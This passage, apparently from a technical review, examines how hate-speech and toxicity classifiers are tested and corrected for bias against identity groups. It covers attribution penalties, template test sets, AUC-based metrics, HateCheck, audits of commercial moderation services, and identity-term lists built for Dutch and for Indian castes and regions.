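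Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran Kennedy and colleagues' experiments, largely with the original code. Their results for ordinary training, deletion of the listed words, and sampling and occlusion are below. The penalty had a strength of 0.1 on Gab and 1.0 on Stormfront.

| Version of BERT | F1, Gab | News accuracy, Gab model | F1, Stormfront | News accuracy, Stormfront model |
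|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.1 ± 7.1 | 70.5% ± 4.7 | 56.5 ± 1.7 | 91.9% ± 2.6 |
| Listed words deleted | 57.8 ± 3.6 | 84.4% ± 3.2 | 55.9 ± 1.5 | 93.5% ± 3.2 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 64.2 ± 3.4 | 74.6% ± 5.7 | 56.9 ± 4.5 | 90.9% ± 2.8 |

On Gab, the scores were lower throughout, but the penalty still raised both F1 and news accuracy, by about four points each, well within the variation between runs. On Stormfront, news accuracy fell by one point, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had found a three-point rise at the same penalty strength. Ordinary BERT already classified more than 90% of the articles correctly in both studies, so there was little room for improvement.

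Purohit and colleagues draw conclusions that don't quite match these figures. They count the Stormfront improvements as reproduced, although news accuracy did not improve. They also say they could not reproduce the claim that the penalty's main advantage over deletion on Gab is higher recall, because their scores were lower than the original ones. But their results support that claim. Recall was 66.2% with the penalty and 56.0% with deletion, a slightly larger gap than in the original, while precision differed by less than three points.

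Purohit and colleagues added a new set of tweets, 6,555 for training and 1,634 for testing. On these tweets, sampling and occlusion raised F1 from 51.6 to 66.4, and plain occlusion raised it to 69.1. If these large gains came from correcting a reliance on group names, deleting the names should also have helped, but it lowered F1 slightly. Something else in the set-up may therefore be responsible, so the results on these tweets are weak evidence that the method removes bias. Purohit and colleagues also say they lacked time to run sampling and occlusion repeatedly for a more detailed comparison.

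### A wider test of explanations

The 2019 and 2020 experiments assume that a word's attribution reveals whether a model is biased, and that lowering the attribution makes the model fairer. In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested both assumptions on a larger scale, using 16 variants of explanation methods. These included plain occlusion and integrated gradients, but not the sampling-and-occlusion method.

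They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa and prompted three larger language models. These were Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. The comments came from two datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. Jigsaw built the second from the Civil Comments archive, so the two are not fully independent. Each comment named one group by race (black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish), and the researchers excluded comments with slurs. The labels record toxicity, although the paper is about hate speech.

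To decide whether a single prediction was biased, they swapped the group named in the comment for each of the other groups and measured how far the model's confidence moved:

$$IU(x)=\left|f(x)-\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}f(x^{(g')})\right|$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the label the model originally predicted, $g$ is the group named in the comment, $x^{(g')}$ is the comment with $g$ replaced by group $g'$, and $|G|$ is the number of groups. Wang and colleagues call the result individual unfairness. For ordinary BERT on Civil Comments, it averaged about 3.2 percentage points for race, 1.3 for religion and 0.7 for gender.

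To test whether attributions can reveal biased predictions, the researchers checked whether the attribution of the group's name in each comment was larger when individual unfairness was larger. The correlations for race in Civil Comments were as follows.

| Explanation method | BERT | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention (how strongly the model connects words) | 0.62 | 0.14 |
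| Integrated gradients, length of the attribution vector | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over the vector | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Plain gradient, length of the vector | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Plain gradient, averaged over the vector | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion was among the best methods for BERT, which supports Kennedy and colleagues' choice to use it. Liu and Avci summed the attributions within a word's vector, which differs from averaging them only by a constant factor. This approach worked moderately well on BERT and hardly at all on Qwen3. Using the vector's length worked better, probably because it prevents positive and negative values from cancelling out.

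How accurately a method explained the model did not predict how well it found bias. Standard tests of accuracy mask the words a method ranks as most important and measure how the prediction changes. On these tests, averaging each word's integrated-gradients vector explained BERT better than taking the vector's length, but it was worse at finding biased predictions. The tests consider every word in a comment, whereas the bias measure tracks how the prediction changes when one group is replaced with another.

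Wang and colleagues also asked Qwen3 whether bias had influenced its answers. The model answered yes for 86 of 4,000, and those answers were less sensitive to swaps than the rest. Flagging the half with the largest gradient attributions worked far better, with individual unfairness averaging 5.0 points in that half and 0.1 in the other. Results were also promising in a small study where participants saw the explanations and then rated how biased 48 predictions seemed. With unsigned occlusion, their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with individual unfairness.

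Explanations were much less useful for choosing a fairer model. The researchers took versions of a model that differed in training or prompting and ranked them by the average attribution of group names in a validation set of 200 to 500 comments. They then checked the ranking against individual unfairness in the test set. No explanation method consistently did as well as swapping the groups in the validation comments and measuring how much the predictions changed, which often takes less computing.

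The attributions of listed words fell sharply in both earlier papers, but that alone does not show that the new models are fairer than the old ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that bias-reduction methods can alter attributions in ways that make them hard to compare between models, though a large attribution is still a useful warning within one model.

To test whether penalties reduce bias, the researchers added the average attribution of the group names to the training error for BERT and RoBERTa. For occlusion, they took the shortcut of hiding all the group names in a comment at once. They averaged the results over three runs.

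The penalties consistently reduced the gaps between groups in false negative rates, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. For race, they also made predictions less sensitive to swaps, and for religion they reduced the gaps in both false positive and false negative rates. Penalties on attention, or on gradients multiplied by the word vectors, balanced fairness and accuracy most reliably. The penalties still helped when the researchers penalised only a few pronouns and tested with a much longer list of gendered words.

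An earlier study by Dimanov and colleagues found that suppressing attributions could hide unfairness and sometimes make it worse. Wang and colleagues attribute their better results to choosing the penalty's strength by fairness as well as accuracy. Liu and Avci chose theirs by F1 alone, which doesn't directly measure differences between groups. The newer procedure is preferable, but Wang and colleagues picked a separate model for each fairness measure, so the best figures for false negatives and for swaps may belong to different models, and a platform can usually deploy only one.

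They also combined a penalty with training on identity swaps. For race, individual unfairness was 0.2 points with this combination, compared with 0.5 with the swaps alone and 2.8 with the penalty alone. A stricter form of the penalty reduced it to almost zero. As with a placeholder, a result that low could mean the model ignores the name altogether. The researchers give no accuracy figures for these combinations.

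The study supports the general idea behind the 2019 and 2020 papers better than it supports their particular claims. Both papers aimed to stop classifiers from flagging harmless texts that name a group. In Wang and colleagues' ordinary BERT models, false positive rates differed by about a point or less between black and white people and between women and men, while false negative rates differed by 9 to 12 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from evening out how often the models missed toxic comments about different groups.

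## Testing a classifier with a list

Wang and colleagues found that swapping the group named in a comment was a better way to identify a fair model than using any explanation of the model's scores. A template test set makes the same swap on a large scale by putting every identity term into the same sentence frames. If "I am gay" scores higher than "I am straight", the difference must come from the identity term.

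### Building the sentences

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the terms, including comparison terms such as "straight" and "white".
2. Write frames with a gap for the term. Some should be clearly harmless and others clearly hateful, whichever group fills the gap.
3. Put every term into every frame.
4. Run the classifier on all the sentences and record the scores.
5. Work out the error rates for each term and compare them with the rates for the whole set.

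Dixon and colleagues built the test set that most later researchers have used or adapted. It has about 77,000 sentences, roughly 1,500 for each of its 50 terms, and half of them are toxic. The harmless frames include "___ people are just like everyone else", and the toxic ones include "I hate all ___". In another toxic frame, the speaker names their own group and then insults the reader. This insult is rude but doesn't attack the group, so anyone testing a hate-speech detector should leave such frames out or label them differently.

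Testers also need a threshold to count errors. Dixon and colleagues chose a separate one for each model, setting it where the model's false positive and false negative rates on ordinary Wikipedia comments were equal. The choice of threshold can change the result completely. If the harmless sentences with "gay" all score between 0.40 and 0.45, a threshold of 0.5 flags none of them and a threshold of 0.35 flags all of them. A team that already runs a classifier should test it at the threshold it uses.

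### Equality differences

Dixon and colleagues summarise the error rates in two numbers, the false positive equality difference and the false negative equality difference:

$$\text{FPED}=\sum_{t\in T}\left|\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t\right| \qquad \text{FNED}=\sum_{t\in T}\left|\text{FNR}-\text{FNR}_t\right|$$

Here $T$ is the list of terms, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates over the whole test set, and $\text{FPR}_t$ and $\text{FNR}_t$ are the rates for sentences containing term $t$. These sums are the "summed gaps" in the results of Dixon and colleagues and of Liu and Avci.

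The table below shows an invented test with four terms, each appearing in the same number of sentences. Overall, the false positive rate is 16% and the false negative rate is 8%.

| Term | False positive rate | Gap from 16% | False negative rate | Gap from 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 40% | 0.24 | 2% | 0.06 |
| Muslim | 20% | 0.04 | 6% | 0.02 |
| straight | 4% | 0.12 | 14% | 0.06 |
| Canadian | 0% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.02 |
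| Sum | | 0.56 | | 0.16 |

"Canadian" adds four times as much to the first sum as "Muslim" does, although the classifier never wrongly flags a sentence about Canadians. The gaps measure distance from the average in either direction, so a reader needs the rate for each term to know which groups are worse off.

Both numbers are sums over terms, so they grow with the list. If the testers added four more terms with the same rates as the first four, the false positive sum would double to 1.12, although the classifier would be just as fair. So sums from lists of different lengths aren't comparable. Dividing by the number of terms helps, since the average gap is 0.14 with either list, but averages are comparable only if the tests use the same terms and frames. For their ordinary models, Dixon and colleagues report a sum of 74.13 and Liu and Avci report 2.77. Both teams used the same frames, but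 these sums don't show which model was fairer.

### Measures that do not need a threshold

Many websites use scores to sort comments rather than delete them, so Dixon and colleagues also wanted a measure based on ranking. AUC, the chance that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one, measures ranking, but computing it separately for each term can hide the bias.

They show this with simulated scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". The model scores both toxic and harmless comments much higher when they contain "short". Toxic comments with "short" still usually outscore harmless comments with "short", so the AUC is 0.93 for all three words. Pinned AUC is the AUC on a mixture of the comments containing a term and an equal number drawn from the whole set. It is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words.

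Members of the same team later advised against using pinned AUC. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues randomly removed half of the harmless sentences from the 1,514 template sentences containing "gay". The pinned AUC for "gay" on an early version of Perspective rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier had not changed.

This happens because pinned AUC is a weighted average of four comparisons, and the weights depend on how many sentences of each kind the test contains. The bias shows up when harmless sentences with "gay" are compared with toxic sentences from the rest of the set. That comparison has a weight of 25% in a balanced test, but by Borkan and colleagues' formula, removing half of those harmless sentences cuts it to about 17%. Real comments are rarely balanced, so pinned AUC could make a classifier look fairer for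 a group just because people attack that group more often.

The team's solution was to report the comparisons separately. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues divide the test set into comments that mention a group and all the others, which they call the background. They then compute three AUCs:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that mention the group.
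- Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC compares toxic background comments with harmless comments about the group. A low value points to false positives.
- Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC compares harmless background comments with toxic comments about the group. A low value points to false negatives.

Suppose two harmless background comments score 0.10 and 0.20, and two toxic ones score 0.70 and 0.80. The next table adds invented scores for three groups, each with a different problem.

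| Group | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Errors at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | Two false positives |
| B | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | Two false negatives |
| C | 0.30, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | One of each |

The scores for group A are too high and those for group B too low, but within each group the classifier scores every toxic comment higher than every harmless one. A separate threshold for each group would therefore correct the errors for A and B, but not for group C, where the classifier cannot separate toxic comments from harmless ones.

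On Dixon and colleagues' templates, the first public version of Perspective had the same problem as group A. For "homosexual", subgroup AUC was 0.98 but BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word was scored as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. Jigsaw later added harmless training examples, and by the sixth version BPSN AUC had risen from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

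A high AUC does not rule out a smaller shift in scores. Borkan and colleagues therefore add two "average equality gaps", which compare comments containing an identity term with background comments, separately for harmless and toxic comments. For "bisexual", the sixth version had a BPSN AUC of 0.99, but its gap for harmless sentences was 0.41 out of a possible 0.5. This means a harmless sentence with "bisexual" outscored a harmless background sentence about 91% of the time. The gap could matter to a site that sorts all its comments by score, though it would not matter to one that deletes only high-scoring comments.

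### Asking people who is mentioned

Templates are limited to the terms on the list. To test on real comments, Borkan and colleagues needed to know which groups each comment mentioned. Matching words would have missed phrases such as "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god", so they had crowd workers answer questions about each comment, such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?", by choosing from a fixed set of options.

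The resulting dataset has 1.8 million comments labelled for toxicity, of which 450,000 also have labels for the groups they mention. About 28% of the comments that mention gay or lesbian people are toxic, compared with 15% of those that mention men and 8% of all comments. These differences would make pinned AUC misleading.

This approach still relies on a list, because workers could choose only from the options given. Some groups are also rarely mentioned. Only 1,291 of the comments mention heterosexual people, even though the researchers used earlier models to select comments likely to mention a group.

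Perspective showed more bias on these comments than on the templates, though the groups it handled worst were mostly the same. The added training examples helped mainly with comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most examples. Across comments of all lengths, the first and sixth versions differed little. A team that tested only on templates would have overestimated the improvement.

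### HateCheck

A template test built around one kind of harmless sentence and one kind of insult shows only whether a classifier reacts to names. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed *HateCheck* to test for other errors. They drew up 59 candidate abilities from earlier research and interviews with 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29 for which they could write short English texts with an undisputed label.

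Each ability has its own test. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, including threats, slurs, dehumanising language and misspelled abuse. The other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Some of the harmless texts quote hate to condemn it, and others use reclaimed slurs.

Five trained annotators checked every text. The researchers dropped 22 texts on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with everything else made from the same frames. This left 3,728 texts. Most come from frames filled with names for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Each group has 421 texts, made from the same set of frames.

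Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models that they had fine-tuned on different collections of tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the share of each group's texts that the classifiers labelled correctly.

| Group | BERT, 24,783 tweets | BERT, 99,996 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
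| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

The first BERT model made about twice as many mistakes on texts about women as on texts about any other group. Roughly three quarters of each group's texts are hateful, so even if the model wrongly flagged every harmless text about women, it must also have missed more than half of the hateful ones. For women, then, the greater danger was that the model would let abuse through, not that it would silence harmless discussion. The second BERT model did worst on texts about disabled people, which suggests that the training tweets mattered more than the type of model.

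A classifier can be about equally accurate for every group and still perform poorly. SiftNinja's accuracy was similar across the seven groups because it labelled nearly everything as harmless, catching only 9% of the hateful texts. Perspective caught 89.5% of them but labelled fewer than half of the harmless texts correctly. It was right on 84.1% of neutral statements such as "I live with two ___", but on only 54.0% of praise such as "___ are great" and 3.8% of negated hate such as "No ___ deserves to die".

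Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on HateCheck shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness, not that it works well in general. They therefore recommend using HateCheck alongside tests on real posts.

### Where frames differ from real posts

Template sentences are short and blunt. HateCheck's texts average about nine words, and some of Dixon and colleagues' are ungrammatical, such as "hug gay". People online write longer posts, refer to earlier ones, make jokes and avoid words they expect a filter to catch.

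Using the same templates for every group also leaves out hate that is specific to one group. "I hate ___" works for both women and Muslims, but a misogynistic stereotype about driving or an antisemitic one about banking targets only one group. A classifier could therefore score the same for every group on the templates and still miss far more of the abuse that one group actually receives. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding texts written for particular groups, though scores would then not be directly comparable across groups.

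Sentence frames are still useful for finding words that strongly affect a classifier's output, because only the identity term changes. Tests on real comments show how often those effects lead to mistakes. However, if a classifier does worse on real comments about one group, those comments may be harder to judge. It makes sense to run both tests and investigate any group for which the classifier does badly on either.

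### Testing on the terms used in training

When researchers use the same list to correct a classifier and to test it, the test measures whether the correction worked on the words it targeted, but provides little evidence about other words.

Kennedy and colleagues, for example, measured false positives only on news articles containing the 25 words that their penalty targeted. The rise in accuracy on those articles is good evidence that the penalty works for listed words. But the list has no term for Hindus, bisexual people or disabled people, so the test would have included articles about them only if those articles also contained a listed word. The model could have kept flagging articles about these groups that contained no listed word as often as before without lowering its score.

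Liu and Avci filled their templates with terms from the list they had used for the penalty, so their results have the same weakness.

On the short comments in Borkan and colleagues' set of real comments, the later version of Perspective improved for most groups, but not for black or Asian people. Jigsaw had added no harmless training examples for either group. A test limited to the terms that had received extra examples would have shown the improvement but missed these two exceptions.

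As a simple precaution, a team could divide its list at random, correct the classifier with one half and test it with the half it held back. Related forms such as "Muslim" and "Muslims" should stay in the same half, since what a model learns about one may carry over to the other. The team can still correct the final classifier with the full list, provided that it reports the results for the held-back terms as its estimate of how the method works on unlisted terms.

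### Audits of commercial services

Outsiders can run these tests on a commercial service without seeing how it works, because they need only its scores. Two audits did this with versions available around 2024.

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) measured how often moderation systems flag harmless text about different groups. They tested Perspective, Google's text moderation, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Meta's Llama Guard and a moderation prompt for Anthropic's Claude. The test data included about 544,000 comments, tweets and similar short texts, and about 24,000 texts more like those people write with generative AI, mostly summaries of films and television episodes.

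They needed to tag each text with any of nine groups it concerned, and did this in four ways:

- For Dixon and colleagues' templates, they used the term in the sentence.
- For Borkan and colleagues' comments, they used the crowd workers' labels.
- For other short texts, they searched for slurs, slang and neutral names taken largely from Wikipedia, leaving out words with common other meanings, such as "black".
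- For films and television, they used Wikipedia categories and tags from the film database IMDb.

A comparison of the word search's tags with the crowd workers' labels found 93% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on the group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only about 0.3% of the labelled comments mention straight people, so a program that never applied that tag would be right about 99.7% of the time, almost matching the word search's 99.8%. The share of relevant comments the search found and the share of its tags that were correct would have been more informative.

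The main measure is a group's false positive rate divided by the overall rate. A value of 2 means that a service wrongly flags harmless texts about the group twice as often as harmless texts in general. Perspective and Google return scores rather than flags, so the researchers compared median scores for those two services. The table shows the worst-affected group for each service.

| Service | Short texts | Generative AI texts |
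|---|---|---|
| Perspective (scores) | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
| Google (scores) | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Anthropic (flags) | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

Each ratio is relative to the classifier's own overall rate, so a classifier with a higher ratio for a group can still wrongly flag a smaller share of the texts about it. Anthropic's prompt wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless generative AI texts, and about 25% of those about men. OpenAI's ratio for men was higher, at 5.05, but its overall rate was only 3%, so it wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless texts about men.

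Violent plots probably explain much of the results for men. Proebsting and colleagues counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for teenagers. When they read samples of the wrongly flagged texts, violence was the most common theme for most services. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the group from that of the story. Google's 3.58 is also hard to interpret, because its service scores topics such as religion and health as well as harms, and the audit used the highest score. A summary about a rabbi could score high just for being about religion.

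The template sentences avoid these complications, but testing OpenAI's filter on them was circular, because OpenAI had trained it on sentences of this kind. On the templates, the filter's ratio was 0.1 for non-Christian groups and zero for six of the other eight, but 1.83 for straight people and 3.59 for LGBT people. On the short texts as a whole, most of which are real comments, non-Christian groups had the worst ratio, at 2.19. The training had largely removed the filter's bias on template sentences without removing it on ordinary writing.

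Proebsting and colleagues considered only harmless texts, so their audit cannot show which services miss hate. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured both how often services miss hate and how often they flag harmless texts. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to Perspective, OpenAI, Google, Amazon Comprehend and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, using four datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The next table gives error rates on two of these datasets. Civil Comments contains real comments, in which the abuse is mostly explicit, and ToxiGen contains largely machine-written sentences, in which the hate is often implicit.

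| Service | False positives, Civil Comments | False negatives, Civil Comments | False positives, ToxiGen | False negatives, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's last figure is probably a misprint, because the reported accuracy of 70.3% would require a false negative rate of about 54% on a balanced dataset.

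Perspective, which did best in Proebsting and colleagues' audit, rarely flagged harmless texts here either, but it missed three quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. Google flagged too much, including 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, half of which were harmless.

Hartmann and colleagues also used identity swaps, replacing terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones. They made 25,738 pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from real posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores on every service, with an average increase of 0.24 for "gay", but terms for Latino people often scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service was the least sensitive to swaps. Another team applied the method to language models in 2026.

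The audit drew no firm conclusion about disabled people. Hartmann and colleagues write that the templates contain no examples for this group, but Dixon and colleagues' terms include "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed". Perhaps none of the 34 word pairs chosen for the swaps used these terms, in which case the gap came from matching one list to another.

Two of the researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives to find out why the services made mistakes. Neutral sentences flagged because they named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives, 20% of Amazon's, 18% of Google's, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's. Many of the others involved slurs, descriptions of discrimination or replies to hate. Most of the false positives would therefore remain even if the services stopped flagging neutral sentences for naming a group.

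The results may no longer hold for these services. Perspective closes after December 31, 2026, and Hartmann and colleagues note that providers can change the other services at any time, often without disclosing which version is running. Anyone choosing a service now would need to rerun the tests, and both teams have published their test code.

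## Checking for missing groups, words and languages

Holding back half of a list shows how well a correction works on deliberately omitted words, but words that nobody thought of are harder to test. Attanasio and colleagues imitated such an oversight by deleting two words for women from Kennedy and colleagues' list and then training a classifier to detect misogyny.

### Removing two words

The researchers trained BERT on 4,000 English tweets, 45% of them misogynistic, using Kennedy and colleagues' sampling-and-occlusion penalty. One version applied the penalty to the full list, and another left out "woman" and "women", the only listed words that also appeared in the test sentences. The test set had 1,464 template sentences, half of them hateful, built from Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini's 12 words for women.

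The table gives AUC on a scale of 0 to 100. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts, weighting each score by the number of texts in that class.

| Version of BERT | Subgroup AUC, templates | BPSN AUC, templates | Weighted F1, templates | Weighted F1, real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.0 | 66.6 | 58.2 | 69.6 |
| Penalty, full list | 78.1 | 76.6 | 51.9 | 57.4 |
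| Penalty, without "woman" and "women" | 68.6 | 67.4 | 38.5 | 51.1 |

Removing the two words from the list eliminated almost all of the benefit. Compared with ordinary training, BPSN AUC was still slightly higher, but subgroup AUC was lower, having fallen by 9.5 points when the words were removed.

The fall is surprisingly large, because only two of the 12 test words, "woman" and "women", were on the list. If nothing had changed for the other ten, those two would have had to lose about 57 points each. More likely, penalising them also changed how the model treated "girl", "wife" and the others. Listing one or two common words for a group may therefore protect some of its rarer ones, but a group with no listed words may get no such protection.

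The experiment has serious weaknesses, though. Even with the full list, the penalty had already cut weighted F1 on real tweets by 12 points, so few teams would have used that classifier. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37% over ten runs, but Attanasio and colleagues don't specify the measure. If they mean AUC points, the typical chance error in a ten-run average is about 12 points, more than the whole fall.

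They were also proposing a rival method that needs no list. They tuned their own method but ran the penalty with Kennedy and colleagues' published settings, and they tested significance only for comparisons with their own method.

Another of their results may also reflect missing words. They applied the full 25-word list to tweets about many kinds of groups, then tested the model on Dixon and colleagues' templates, whose 50 terms include only nine of the 25. Subgroup AUC was 56.2 with the penalty and 69.4 without it. They don't report scores separately for listed and unlisted terms, so the missing words may not be the only cause of the drop.

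### Translating a list

Attanasio and colleagues also translated Kennedy and colleagues' list into Italian with Google Translate, keeping both the masculine and feminine forms of a word where Italian has them. They used the translated list to train an Italian version of BERT on 5,000 texts from a misogyny dataset. They then tested the model on 1,908 template sentences containing Fersini, Nozza and Rosso's 18 Italian words for women.

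The translated list did not improve the bias measures. Subgroup AUC was 45.5 and BPSN AUC was 45.9 with the penalty, compared with 47.3 and 47.5 with ordinary training. Weighted F1 on real texts fell slightly, from 81.6 to 80.3.

The evidence is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that simply translating a list is not an option. Every version of BERT they tested scored below 50 on these measures, which is worse than chance, so the templates could hardly show which method was better. They also didn't test a version with a list compiled by Italian speakers. Even a perfect translation would have had few words for women, because the English list had few.

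A list translated from English can miss groups and word forms, because the groups that people attack differ between countries and many languages have several forms of a word where English has one.

### A list made for Dutch

For these reasons, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, compiled a Dutch list by hand. They included "Moroccan", because Moroccans are a large minority in the Netherlands, and left out "Sikh", which they judged irrelevant to hate speech there. The list has 85 terms for nationality, skin colour, gender, sexuality, religion, age and ideology. Some terms, such as "allochtoon" (a person of foreign origin), have no close English equivalent.

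A list compiled with local knowledge still needs checking. Dutch often has separate words for a person and the matching adjective, so the Dutch list has both "Nederlander" (a Dutch person) and "Nederlands" (Dutch). To keep the list simple, the researchers left out plural nouns and allowed only one form of each adjective. Leaving out plurals is a serious omission, since people usually attack groups in the plural. The paper's first example of hate speech is "All Moroccans are troublemakers", but the Dutch plural "Marokkanen" is not on the list. The list also has no words for Poles, Hindus or disabled people, and it misspells "Antilliaan", a person from the Dutch Caribbean.

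Bauer and colleagues found 2,649 posts containing a listed term in a collection of Dutch social media posts. They then made new training examples by identity swap, in four ways:

- They asked a language model to find the group terms in a post and replace them as it saw fit, which produced 15,175 posts.
- They gave a language model the list and asked it to choose replacements from there, which produced 21,562.
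- They tried every listed term in every post and kept the results that GPT-2, an early language model, rated at least as likely as the original. This produced 49,104.
- They sorted the terms by kind of group and by grammar, and replaced nouns only with nouns and adjectives only with adjectives, which produced 20,393.

All four methods made mistakes. The GPT-2 method turned "pitiful immigrant" into "pitiful Turkish", using an adjective where Dutch needs a noun. Sorting by grammar prevented most such errors but still turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". A language model without the list wrote more natural Dutch, but it once changed a football club's colours from red, black and green to "student, teacher and principal".

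The team used each set of posts to train BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT that others had already fine-tuned to detect hate speech. To test fairness, they translated 34 of Dixon and colleagues' shortest templates and put each of the 85 terms into every template, making 2,890 sentences. The first three columns of results below show how much the model's labels changed when one term replaced another, where 0 means no change. The last column shows how many real offensive posts the model labelled correctly.

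| Training | Harmless templates | Toxic templates | Average | Recall, offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 91% |
| Language model, free choice | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 81% |
| Language model, with the list | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Rated by GPT-2 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 81% |
| Sorted by grammar | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 80% |

The new training made labels for harmless sentences almost independent of the group mentioned, but labels for toxic sentences became less consistent. For religion, the score on toxic sentences, where higher means less consistent, rose from 0.02 to between 0.20 and 0.25. Skin colour was an exception, and its score fell from 0.31 to between 0.11 and 0.27.

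Bauer and colleagues suggest that unrealistic swaps may have introduced new biases. The retrained models also flagged fewer offensive posts (last column), which suggests another explanation. They had probably become less likely to flag anything, which by itself would improve their scores on the harmless templates. If toxic sentences now score close to the threshold, replacing one group's name with another can more easily change the label.

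Overall accuracy rose from 75% to between 77% and 79%. All four models had nearly the same results for individual labels, but the paper reports an F1 of 0.61 for the two trained on swaps by a language model and 0.79 for the other two. The lower figures seem to be unweighted averages over the labels and the higher ones weighted averages, so the gap is not evidence that language models make worse swaps.

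The study shows that researchers can build a usable list for another language with a reasonable amount of work. But the team didn't test a translated list, and they used the same 85 terms for training and testing, so the study doesn't establish that a list built this way works better than a translated one.

### Castes and regional communities in India

A list can omit whole kinds of groups if its makers have only their own country in mind. Neither Dixon and colleagues' list nor Kennedy and colleagues' has a word for any caste (an inherited social rank) or for the people of any Indian region. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) found that Perspective gave "You are a Tamilian!" a toxicity score of 0.74, compared with 0.17 for "You are a Californian!". Templates filled with words from either American list would not have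 revealed this difference.

In *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022), Bhatt, Dev and colleagues compiled English terms for India's regions, castes and religions. They swapped these terms in sentences from Indian news and magazines, for example changing "Gujarati people love food" to "Kashmiri people love food". They ran the sentences through a common sentiment model, which scores how positive a text is.

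"Dalit" and "OBC" (Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes) lowered the sentiment scores, as did "Muslim" and "Hindu", while "Jain" and "Christian" raised them. A sentiment model is not a hate-speech detector, so this shows only that some models have learned associations with these words. But the results also suggest that comparison terms chosen for one country may not suit another. American testers often treat "Christian" as the majority term, but Christians are 2.3% of India's population.

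No list of Indian identity terms can be complete. Bhatt and colleagues point out that India has thousands of caste identities and hundreds of regional ones, and that no authoritative source lists them. Their own caste terms are broad categories such as "Brahmin" and "Dalit" rather than the names of individual castes. They also tried to collect stereotypes about castes, but the results were unreliable, possibly because their annotators didn't know the groups well enough.

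Later work is more detailed but still has gaps. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) groups caste and community names by religion, but leaves out Christian castes on the grounds that caste divides Christians relatively little. It therefore omits the castes that exist among Catholics in Goa.

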